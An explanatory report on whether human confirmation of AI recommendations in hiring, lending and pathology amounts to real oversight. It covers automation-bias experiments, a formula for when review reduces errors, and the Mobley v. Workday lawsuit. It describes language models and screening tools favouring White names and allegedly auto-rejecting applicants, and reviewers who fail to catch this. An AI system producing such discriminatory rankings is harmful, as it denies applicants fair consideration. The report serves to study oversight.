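# AI recommendations in hiring, credit and medical treatment, and whether human confirmation is real oversight

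## How an AI recommendation can decide a case that a person signs

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help choose whom to interview for a job, whom to lend money to and how to treat a patient. The system produces a recommendation, which here means any output about a person that a decision-maker sees or that filters what they see, such as a score, rank, label, forecast or proposed action. A person then usually takes the formal decision. Human confirmation is that person's approval of the recommendation before it takes effect, and an override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. Human oversight is a stricter standard that requires review by someone who can detect a wrong recommendation and change the outcome. Confirmation may or may not meet that standard, and the signature on the file does not show whether it did, but laws in Colorado, the United Kingdom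 and the European Union attach consequences to the difference.

Three invented cases show how software can influence a decision that a person signs. An accountant is one of 1,000 applicants for a job; software ranks the applications and a recruiter opens the top 50. A man asks his bank for a loan; a model gives him a score of 590, below the bank's cut-off of 600, and the loan officer's screen opens with "decline" already ticked. A hospital chooses a cancer patient's drug using a genetic test that is reliable only if the tissue sample has a high enough share of tumour cells, and software shows the pathologist its own estimate of that share. The recruiter, the loan officer and a doctor sign, but how much each of them decided depends on how the software's output affected the case before they signed.

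### Routes from the output to the outcome

The accountant's application may never reach a human reader. Pre-screening sorts cases before a person looks, so people see some cases late or never. If she ranks 400th, she loses her chance when the system ranks her, and the recruiter who signs the shortlist forms no view of her. Score cut-offs can have the same effect. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a design with two cut-offs, in which the system accepts every case above the upper one, rejects every case below the lower one, and sends only the ambiguous cases between them to a reviewer. The paper treats this as a trade-off between accuracy and the cost of review, and its simulations show regions where extra review improves accuracy very little. The design depends on the system's confidence being a good guide to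 its correctness, because no reviewer sees the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

Even when a reviewer could open every file, the order of the files can affect who is chosen. In *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023) drew on work with the human resources department of a large European company. Its officers aimed to spend one minute on each candidate, could sort the pool by fields such as last name, and sometimes searched only part of it. The paper distinguishes officers who evaluate everyone and choose the best from officers who stop once they have found enough acceptable candidates. If two candidates both meet the minimum for a single place, an officer who stops early gives it to whoever comes first and never evaluates the other. In the paper's simulations of a screener who tires, similar candidates receive different evaluations depending on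 their position, even when the shortlist meets its diversity quota. When an AI system supplies the order, its ranking can affect the outcome in the same ways. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes the effect as one of exposure, which falls with rank, so recruiters give top-ranked candidates a disproportionate share of their attention whether or not they hire them.

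The borrower's score of 590 becomes a recommendation only because somebody at the bank set a cut-off of 600, and the ticked box makes that recommendation the easiest thing to follow. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) offers a model of why this matters. In the model, a decision-maker who acts against a recommendation faces an extra expected loss, which is larger when the risk score gives less support to the chosen action. The decision-maker therefore follows recommendations too much. A score shown without a recommendation can have the same effect, since a doctor may read a high risk score as advice to test. The model describes a mechanism but does not measure how strong the effect is in a bank or a clinic.

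For the pathologist there is a measurement. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first figure one meets, and researchers gauge it by how far a person moves from their own estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (advice − own estimate)

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the same experts judged the same images with an AI estimate shown. In a regression on the final estimates, the expert's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure 0.44. A weight of 0 for the AI's figure would mean that the experts ignored it, and 1 that they adopted it. Under a ten-second countdown, the weights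 were 0.50 for the expert's earlier figure and 0.48 for the AI's.

Moving about halfway toward independent, well-meant advice is roughly what a rational person would do, and the experts did become more accurate on average with the AI. Without the countdown, their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But the AI's figure still influenced them when it was poor, though less strongly. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the estimate also determines whether the sample passes. If an expert would have said 20% but moves halfway to an AI figure of 34%, the estimate becomes 27% and the sample passes. In 560 assisted assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake of their own in 29 cases and giving up a right judgement for a wrong one in 38. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of these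 switches may be ordinary variation.

In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on product ratings, AI summaries swayed people more when they came before other users' reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either order.

Finally, rejecting a recommendation can take more work than accepting it. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. According to *Automating the hostile environment*, by Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained internal documents, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office told the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that the tool only recommends, that managers set no targets for accepting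 or rejecting, and that staff should reject any action that is not appropriate. Both accounts can be true, because staff may be free to reject a recommendation even if doing so takes more work. Privacy International's later *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the ICO on 18 August 2025, challenges the tool's large-scale processing of migrants' data.

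Requiring people to justify overriding an AI may suppress bad overrides along with good ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company emissions tables. Some workers had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They made fewer corrections and missed more errors than the others, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%, a gap that disappeared in a fuller statistical model).

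### Automation bias

These routes produce what can be called a co-decision, in which the AI output and a person's judgement both shape the outcome, whoever signs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, goes further in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It argues that a process has in effect become automated if the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and it adopts the term "quasi-automation" for such human decisions.

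The psychological tendency behind this is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The report adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the loan officer declines the loan although the payslips in the file contradict the income figure behind the score. An omission error is missing something the system did not flag. For example, a doctor who relies on software to warn of dangerous drug combinations may overlook one that raised no alert. Omission errors are harder for an auditor to find because the log contains no warning that anyone dismissed.

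An early experiment, *Automation*, compared how people handled identical events with and without an automated aid. The omission errors came from having the aid, not from general carelessness. The aid also modestly improved performance on events where it did not fail, so the finding does not justify removing such aids.

The pathologists abandoned a right answer 38 times, making this kind of commission error in about 7% of assessments. Rosbach and colleagues cite rates of 6 to 11% from earlier medical studies. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the risk when the AI is wrong must be higher.

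People can become more likely to miss a system's errors when it is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found significantly more automation bias errors among people using constantly accurate automation than among people whose automation varied between high and low accuracy. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports a similar result from experiments on the form of assistance. People who received direct answers relied on them more over time and were then worse at spotting even obvious errors. A reviewer who has confirmed several hundred sound recommendations has good reason to expect the next one to be sound.

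### The arithmetic of confirmation

For a yes/no decision, three numbers settle whether review helps. Let e be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. The detection rate d is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the false override rate f is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Wrong recommendations survive review in e(1−d) of all cases. The reviewer turns right answers into wrong ones in (1−e)f of all cases. The final error rate is the sum:

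final error rate = e(1−d) + (1−e)f

Without review, the error rate would be e, so review reduces errors only when e·d is greater than (1−e)·f. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases if the AI is wrong in 5% of them.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden | Correct recommendations overridden | Final errors | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 50 (5.0%) | 100% |
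| d = 30%, f = 2% | 15 | 19 | 54 (5.4%) | 96.6% |
| d = 68%, f = 0 | 34 | 0 | 16 (1.6%) | 96.6% |

The reviewer who catches 30% of the errors leaves the organisation slightly worse off than if it used the AI alone. The other catches 68% and overrides no correct recommendations. Both override 34 recommendations in 1,000, so a manager who looks only at agreement rates cannot tell them apart. Neither a high agreement rate nor a seemingly adequate number of overrides proves whether a reviewer is providing real oversight.

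The condition also becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. At e = 5% the detection rate must be more than 19 times the false override rate, and at e = 1% more than 99 times. Real reviewers can fall well short of these ratios. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos and asked experts to check it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. If every objection had become an override in a yes/no decision, review would have reduced errors only if the AI was wrong in more than about 18.5% of cases. With an AI error rate of 5%, review would have raised the error rate to 12.3%. In practice, the experts rarely changed their own ratings, even after spotting a problem, so a reviewer's doubts may not affect the outcome.

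The value of d depends on the kind of error and the system, not just on the reviewer. Workers in the study by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of garbled figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the task's definitions to recognise. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that even untrained people significantly reduced the false matches made by commercial face recognition software. At the strictest setting, the software made fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones were harder to see, and the reviewers' detection rate fell by more than half.

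People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images, although they knew the proportion in advance. Taking the majority vote of seven students made the misses more frequent, because when each voter is wrong more often than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong. Looking for rare cancer cells is a different task from looking for rare AI mistakes, but a person who reviews a system that is 95% accurate is also looking for something rare. A second signature may not help if both signatories have grown used to finding nothing.

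The formula has limits. It counts all errors alike, although wrongly refusing a treatment and wrongly approving one do very different harm. With more than two options, a reviewer can also replace a wrong recommendation with another wrong answer. And to calculate either d or f, someone has to establish afterwards which recommendations were right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes separate counts of machine errors the reviewer corrected, machine errors the reviewer accepted, correct outputs the reviewer needlessly changed, and unclear cases that went to someone else. Few override logs would be enough to count the accepted errors and the needless changes without a further check.

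Pre-screening puts part of the caseload outside the formula. If 1,000 people apply and the recruiter sees only the top 50, she cannot correct mistakes about the other 950 however careful she is, so d is zero for them. If 40 of the applicants are strong and the ranking places 25 of them in the top 50, a perfect recruiter keeps those 25 and rejects the 25 weak candidates on the list. She has overridden half of the recommendations she saw and cut the errors from 40 (25 weak people on the list and 15 strong people off it) to 15. By every measure based on the cases she saw, this is excellent oversight. The 15 remaining errors are all strong applicants whom nobody considered, more than a third of the 40.

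### Questions to put to each case

Writers on human oversight describe similar conditions for making it effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) requires that the overseer have causal power over the result, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes items on training, workload and the right to stop a system without reprisal. For a single decision, these conditions mean that the person signing needs information, competence, time, authority and incentive.

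The reviewer needs to see more than the recommendation. The loan officer needs the payslips as well as the score, and the recruiter needs some view of the candidates below the cutoff. It also matters whether the reviewer formed an opinion before seeing the output, since Sterz and colleagues warn that an anchor makes people pay selective attention to information that agrees with it.

Human oversight depends partly on whether the reviewer could have recognised a wrong answer. Reviewers often miss errors when they lack the relevant knowledge, as the 31% detection rate for errors of definition shows. The pathologists with more years in the field relied less on the AI. But general seniority is a poor substitute for skill in the task under review, and even a skilled reviewer may not know where a particular system tends to fail.

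Time per file is easier to check, because it is the hours worked divided by the number of files. At a minute each, 1,000 applications take nearly 17 hours and 50 take 50 minutes, which is much of the reason pre-screening exists. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure did not make pathologists abandon right answers more often. When they did abandon them, however, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with a countdown, compared with 19.4 without one. Each average is based on only 19 cases.

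A reviewer may have the formal power to reject a recommendation but little freedom to do so in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers were allowed to change a category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

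Whether reviewers object to a recommendation can also depend on what they stand to gain or lose by doing so. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number issued, and many employees passed them without proper review. A hiring manager can face a milder conflict. The manager must invite the strongest candidates and also watch for unfairness in the ranking, but correcting it may mean inviting people who look weaker on paper. Paying reviewers for accuracy may not help. When Beck and colleagues offered a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of their workers, accuracy did not improve.

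## A résumé-screening experiment with biased recommendations

A hiring manager can correct an unfair ranking only if the ranking doesn't sway their judgment. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people resist an AI system's recommendations when it favors applicants of one race over equally qualified applicants of another. Many employers rely on human review to guard against biased software. In a 2024 survey cited in the paper, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

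### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had usable data from 528. In each of four rounds, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's assigned group. The fifth was a decoy whose résumé described experience in a different occupation. Including him disguised the purpose of the study and exposed inattentive participants. The AI never recommended him.

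The other four had to be equally good, so the researchers used ChatGPT to write eight work histories for each of 16 occupations, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings in each occupation. The match was imperfect, since each history received only about five ratings and the four home health aides still differed considerably. The researchers then signalled each candidate's race through names such as Gary O'Brien and positions in student and ethnic associations. Eight occupations, including nurse practitioner and sales engineer, paid well and counted as high status, while the other eight, including housekeeper and usher, counted as low status.

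A green tick marked the candidates whom the AI recommended and a red cross marked the rest. No AI system was running, because the researchers set the ticks themselves. The first round had no recommendations. The other three came in random order:

- In the neutral round, one White and one non-White candidate had a tick.
- In the severely biased round, both candidates of one race had a tick and neither of the others did.
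- In the moderately biased round, the recommendations favoured one race at a rate taken from real models.

To find that rate, the researchers had three language models rank résumés for the same 16 occupations. The models significantly favoured White names over Black names in 44 of 48 tests. Some participants saw recommendations that favoured White candidates at the models' own rates, which averaged between 61% and 84% depending on the racial comparison and job type. Others saw recommendations that favoured the non-White candidates at the same rates.

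### How closely choices followed the recommendations

Anyone who avoided the decoy had to choose both candidates of one race and one of the other. The researchers therefore measured which race received two of the three places. The paper labels its conditions by whether they fit a stereotype, but the table below groups them by which candidates the AI favoured. The percentages show how often the AI favoured the White candidates and how often participants gave them two places, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

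| Recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | Participants, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, favouring White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, favouring non-White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, favouring White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
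| Severe, favouring non-White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without AI, and with neutral AI, participants showed no significant preference for either race. Under moderate bias, their choices closely matched the AI's rates, with no significant difference. Under severe bias, their choices were somewhat less extreme than the AI's.

Participants followed the AI's recommendations about 90% of the time only when the bias was severe and the job was high status. The figure was about 85% for severe bias in low-status jobs and between 70% and 77% for moderate bias. Press accounts often omit these conditions. HR Dive, a trade publication, mentioned the severe bias but not the job's status. The headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, omits both conditions and mislabels the participants as recruiters.

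With three interview places for four qualified candidates, each has a 75% chance if race plays no part. When participants gave the favoured race two places 90% of the time, each favoured candidate had a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others 55%. Under moderate bias in high-status jobs, the chances were about 88% and 63%. The design limited the effect of the bias, because even a participant who took both of the AI's choices had one place left to fill. With only two places, a participant who took both choices would have excluded the other race entirely.

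The main result is fairly secure. Of the 16 comparisons between a biased condition and either the round without AI or the neutral round, 13 were statistically significant. The round without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference between it and later rounds, but this problem does not affect comparisons with the neutral round. The researchers discarded the 15% of rounds in which the participant chose the decoy, which makes inattention a less likely explanation. They discarded other rounds because an error had given some early participants the wrong proportions of recommendations.

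### What participants thought, and the implicit association test

After the tasks, 53% of participants called the recommendations good, 40% fair and only 8% poor. Even those with a low opinion of the AI sometimes followed it. Among the 15% who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias moved choices by only 4 percentage points on average when it fitted the stereotype (White candidates for high-status jobs, non-White candidates for low-status ones), but by 49 points when it ran the opposite way. The researchers suggest that people may discount a bias more readily when it takes a familiar form. But these subgroups are small, and the 8% who called the recommendations poor were only about 42 people, divided among several conditions. Participants also gave a single opinion of the neutral, moderate and severe rounds together, so it only roughly indicates what they thought of any one recommendation.

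The researchers also measured participants' associations between race and status with an implicit association test (IAT), which times how quickly a person sorts words and pictures into paired categories. Someone who sorts faster when White faces share a key with words such as "competent" than when they share one with words such as "incompetent" is said to associate White people with high status. Participants showed a modest association of this kind on average. Neither their individual scores, their stated beliefs about race and status, nor their hiring experience helped explain their choices in the main exploratory analysis.

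Some participants took the test before screening and others afterwards. Many employers already use such tests in unconscious-bias training, so an effect on screening would be useful to them. For high-status jobs, taking the test first raised the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates by about 13%. The University of Washington, where three of the four researchers work, described this result as "bias dropped 13%".

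Test order and job status interacted significantly, but none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was significant. The estimate also averages over rounds with and without AI, and there was no significant evidence that the test reduced the AI's influence on people's choices. In the comparison of White and Asian candidates, the change came mainly because participants chose Asian candidates less often for low-status jobs. This is less stereotyped, but it does not help an Asian man who wants to work as an usher. An employer could reasonably try a five-minute test, but has little basis for relying on it to protect applicants from a biased system.

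### From online participants to recruiters

The participants were not necessarily recruiters. They earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, and no real applicant gained or lost a job. Most importantly, the experiment deliberately used equally qualified candidates, so following the AI did not mean choosing weaker ones. Someone who must choose three of four equally good people may sensibly use a recommendation to break the tie.

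This limits what the experiment can show about automation bias, but it also shows a weakness in reviewing files one at a time. Every ticked candidate deserved an interview, so no single recommendation was wrong and a detection rate cannot be calculated. The discrimination lies in the pattern, and an employer can find it only by comparing selection rates between groups over many decisions.

Professionals follow bad advice even when it favors a clearly weaker candidate. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, showed 694 French professionals involved in recruitment two résumés for a post as human resources manager, one of them clearly more suitable. With no advice, 35.8% ranked the weaker résumé first. When an algorithm supposedly recommended the weaker one, 55.4% did. When the same advice supposedly came from a human expert, 40% did, although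 participants said they trusted the human more. More experienced recruiters were somewhat more likely to follow the algorithm's bad advice, the opposite of the pattern among the pathologists.

These recruiters would have made poor overseers. They rejected the algorithm's wrong advice about 45% of the time, but they also rejected its right advice about a third of the time, assuming the groups receiving each kind were about equal in size. At those rates, review reduces errors only if the algorithm is wrong in more than roughly 40% of cases. That 40% threshold may not apply to other vacancies, because the experiment used a single pair of résumés, which many participants misjudged even without advice.

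People follow AI recommendations much less when the models are real and money is at stake. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an arithmetic task, for the hiring group, or a repayment game, for the lenders. Some had help from a model that used gender and nationality, some from a model that ignored both, and some had no AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

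This is far from 90%, yet the discriminatory model affected who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals leaned slightly towards women. This preference disappeared with the model that ignored gender, and with the discriminatory model they favoured men instead. The discriminatory model also shifted choices against Italians. Participants followed it as readily as the model that ignored gender, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. A low agreement rate can therefore look like independent judgement even when the software is changing the outcome for a whole group.

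People may also correct a bias without noticing it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 260 participants could edit an algorithm's scores for job applicants. About 60% of those given a biased algorithm did not notice the bias even when asked directly, but the group as a whole changed the scores more than people given an unbiased algorithm did. Participants with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were more likely to miss the bias, so such correction may fail where applicants most need it.

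In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and varied the quality of the AI that assisted them. According to a summary by Harvard's D3 institute, recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to select its candidate automatically. Employers would still be unwise to buy a worse system just to keep recruiters alert, because good AI can add information that a résumé lacks. In the two experiments of *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with the help of reports from AI-run interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen by résumé screening. The advantage may be larger in early-career technical hiring, where résumés contain relatively little information. The result supports using the reports, but it does not show how often recruiters would notice a bad one.

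The most direct challenge to the pessimistic reading comes from a study of recruiters at work. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. A real recommender system listed 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters could use or ignore the list, and could also search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves.

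The measure was a woman's chance of selection divided by a man's, so a value of 1 means equal chances. When recruiters looked at the AI's list, the ratio was 0.71 among its top candidates but 0.85 among the people they contacted, so these recruiters did not simply reproduce the AI's skew. The ratio was 0.79 among people contacted from the list and 0.88 among those found by searching afterwards. When recruiters skipped the list, the ratio was 0.81. This is weak evidence that the AI helped, because recruiters chose when to use the list, and the vacancies where they skipped it may have differed. The comparison between the AI's top candidates and the recruiters' contacts is more reliable because it covers the same vacancies.

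The ratio compares women with men across all available CVs, without adjusting for who was qualified, and women remained under-represented in about 85% of job categories. Still, the direction is the opposite of what the experiment by Wilson and colleagues would suggest. Part of the reason may be that Jobindex hides names and photographs, whereas the experiment made race conspicuous. Jobindex recruiters could also look elsewhere for candidates, while the online participants could choose only among the five people shown to them. A recruiter who opens only the top of a ranked list, produced by the kind of software at issue in the lawsuit against Workday, is in much the same position as those participants.

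## Applicant-ranking software in use: the Workday lawsuit and UK employers

Workday, a Californian company, sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case that began in a San Francisco federal court in February 2023, rejected applicants claim that Workday's AI tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Workday answers that its customers decide whom to reject. By early December 2026, courts had issued several procedural rulings in the case, but none had found that the software discriminated against anyone.

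### What Mobley alleges and how Workday answers

Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours. PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* describes an application submitted at 12:55 a.m. and rejected at 1:50 a.m. Mobley infers that no person made the decision. A rejection at that hour is fair evidence that no recruiter studied the application, but weaker evidence that AI rejected it, because a simple rule about a required licence could trigger the same email.

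The dispute now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and gives the employer a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight grades how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday acquired in April 2024.

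A Workday spokesperson told HR Dive that the tools make no hiring decisions, that customers keep full control, and that the technology looks only at job qualifications. Customers can also switch the features off or ignore them. The plaintiffs point to Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". To disposition an application is to record its outcome, which for most applicants is rejection. Even if Workday's account is accurate, the plaintiffs could still have a grievance, because a recruiter can read only the applications labelled "strong" and click "reject" on the rest.

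### Why the court treated Workday as a possible agent

The discrimination laws in the case mainly bind employers, and Workday was not hiring for any of these jobs. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint because the complaint did not support his argument that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent. He filed a more detailed complaint in February 2024, and that July Judge Rita Lin let the agent claim proceed.

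Her reasoning starts from the wording of the statutes. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that an agent can be liable as an employer in its own right if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform. The principle dates back to at least 1984, when an appeal court decided one of the precedents cited in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. Employers traditionally decide which applicants to reject and which to advance to interview, and Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated this function to the software.

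Lin showed the limit of the theory with a hypothetical employer that sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview anyone above a cut-off. The employer has discriminated, but the maker of the spreadsheet software is not its agent, because the software only applied the employer's rule. Workday argued that its tools also only applied employers' criteria. Lin held that the complaint plausibly described software that was instead "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

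On this theory, a vendor's liability depends on what its software contributes, so the vendor can still be liable when a recruiter takes the last step. But Lin was deciding a motion to dismiss, which the employment lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls a legal "So what?" The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then provide a claim. It has not been proven that employers delegated rejection to the software.

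Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, a theory under which a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended it to. For the age claim, the plaintiffs must identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity.

### The certification of May 2025

On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over, so that they could join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard as a "low bar", and the only legal consequence of this preliminary certification was the notice itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the group as people who applied through Workday's platform from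 24 September 2020 onwards and did not receive an "employment recommendation". Three conditions must hold:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday's system rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday objected that it did not recommend applicants, so the group had no members. Lin found this hard to reconcile with Workday's own description of Candidate Skills Match, and reasoned that a person labeled "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. She left the two sides to settle which labels count as a denial, including whether anything below "strong" would.

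The third condition covers applicants whom a recruiter rejected after seeing the software's result. Workday argued that employers use its features in different ways, but Lin held that the claims could proceed together however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. The alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so the plaintiffs need not show that they would otherwise have got the job. An applicant whom the employer would have rejected anyway could therefore ask for an order to stop the practice, though perhaps not for damages.

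If that is the injury, a recruiter's later approval does not undo it. The recruiter still matters to causation, because a disparity in who gets hired could come from employers' own preferences. Lin accepted that Workday could make this argument later, when the court examines the evidence more strictly. The software's influence may be hard to separate from those preferences, since the AI's recommendations shifted people's choices in the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

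Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, and that the notice could invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), more than 15,000 people had joined the lawsuit by October 2026.

### Rulings and motions in 2026

On 6 March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants, as well as existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. She did not decide whether the software disadvantaged older people. Workday had argued that the law did not cover applicants because Congress's attempts to add them had failed, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday take that question straight to the appeal court, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

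The March ruling also dismissed the claims under Californian law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs amend them. On 22 June Lin allowed the amended claims to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that the plaintiffs now alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its Californian headquarters, which was enough of a link to the state even for applicants who live elsewhere. The plaintiff bringing the disability claim has asthma and a history of cancer. She alleges that screening tools can detect indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and that these led to her rejections.

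Workday also argued in June that it could be liable as an agent under Californian law only if its customers were liable. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an agent is directly liable for its own part in activities that the state's employment law regulates. At least for these claims, the plaintiffs should not have to prove first that a particular employer broke the law. She removed two other additions, an Asian American applicant's race claim and a claim about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to make them.

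The plaintiffs have had less success obtaining evidence. On 29 May a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot use these results to check whether this is true.

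In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. Their experts reported that rejections of Black applicants were more than 18 standard deviations from the expected outcome, and those of women more than 15, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from Duane Morris, a law firm that advises employers. Chance almost certainly does not explain gaps like these, but they may still be small. If employers reject about 90% of applicants and each of two groups has a million members, a difference of less than one percentage point in their rejection rates reaches 18 standard deviations. With 10,000 people in each group, the difference would have to be nearly eight points. A gap in rejections also does not show whether the software or the recruiters produced it.

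Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the new classes and the other asking Lin to break up the age group so that its members would have to sue individually. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, and that most customers never used Candidate Skills Match. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. If that is accurate, the age claim has a serious gap, since the plaintiffs must eventually prove both a disparity and its cause.

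Workday makes a weaker argument from the plaintiffs' declarations, which describe applications to 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday says the applications ended in rejection or silence in both cases. This shows that a rejection through Workday's platform is poor evidence that AI was involved, but not that the features made no difference. People join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so their declarations would report rejection in both cases even if the features had changed many applicants' chances. A fair test would compare success rates with the features on and off for each group of applicants, counting everyone who applied.

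Lin has not ruled on either motion and is due to hear both on 9 March 2027. Even a final judgment might not settle what the software did. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two other hiring cases involving allegations about AI, and notes that an employer can defeat such a claim without a court deciding whether it used AI.

### What UK employers thought their staff were reviewing

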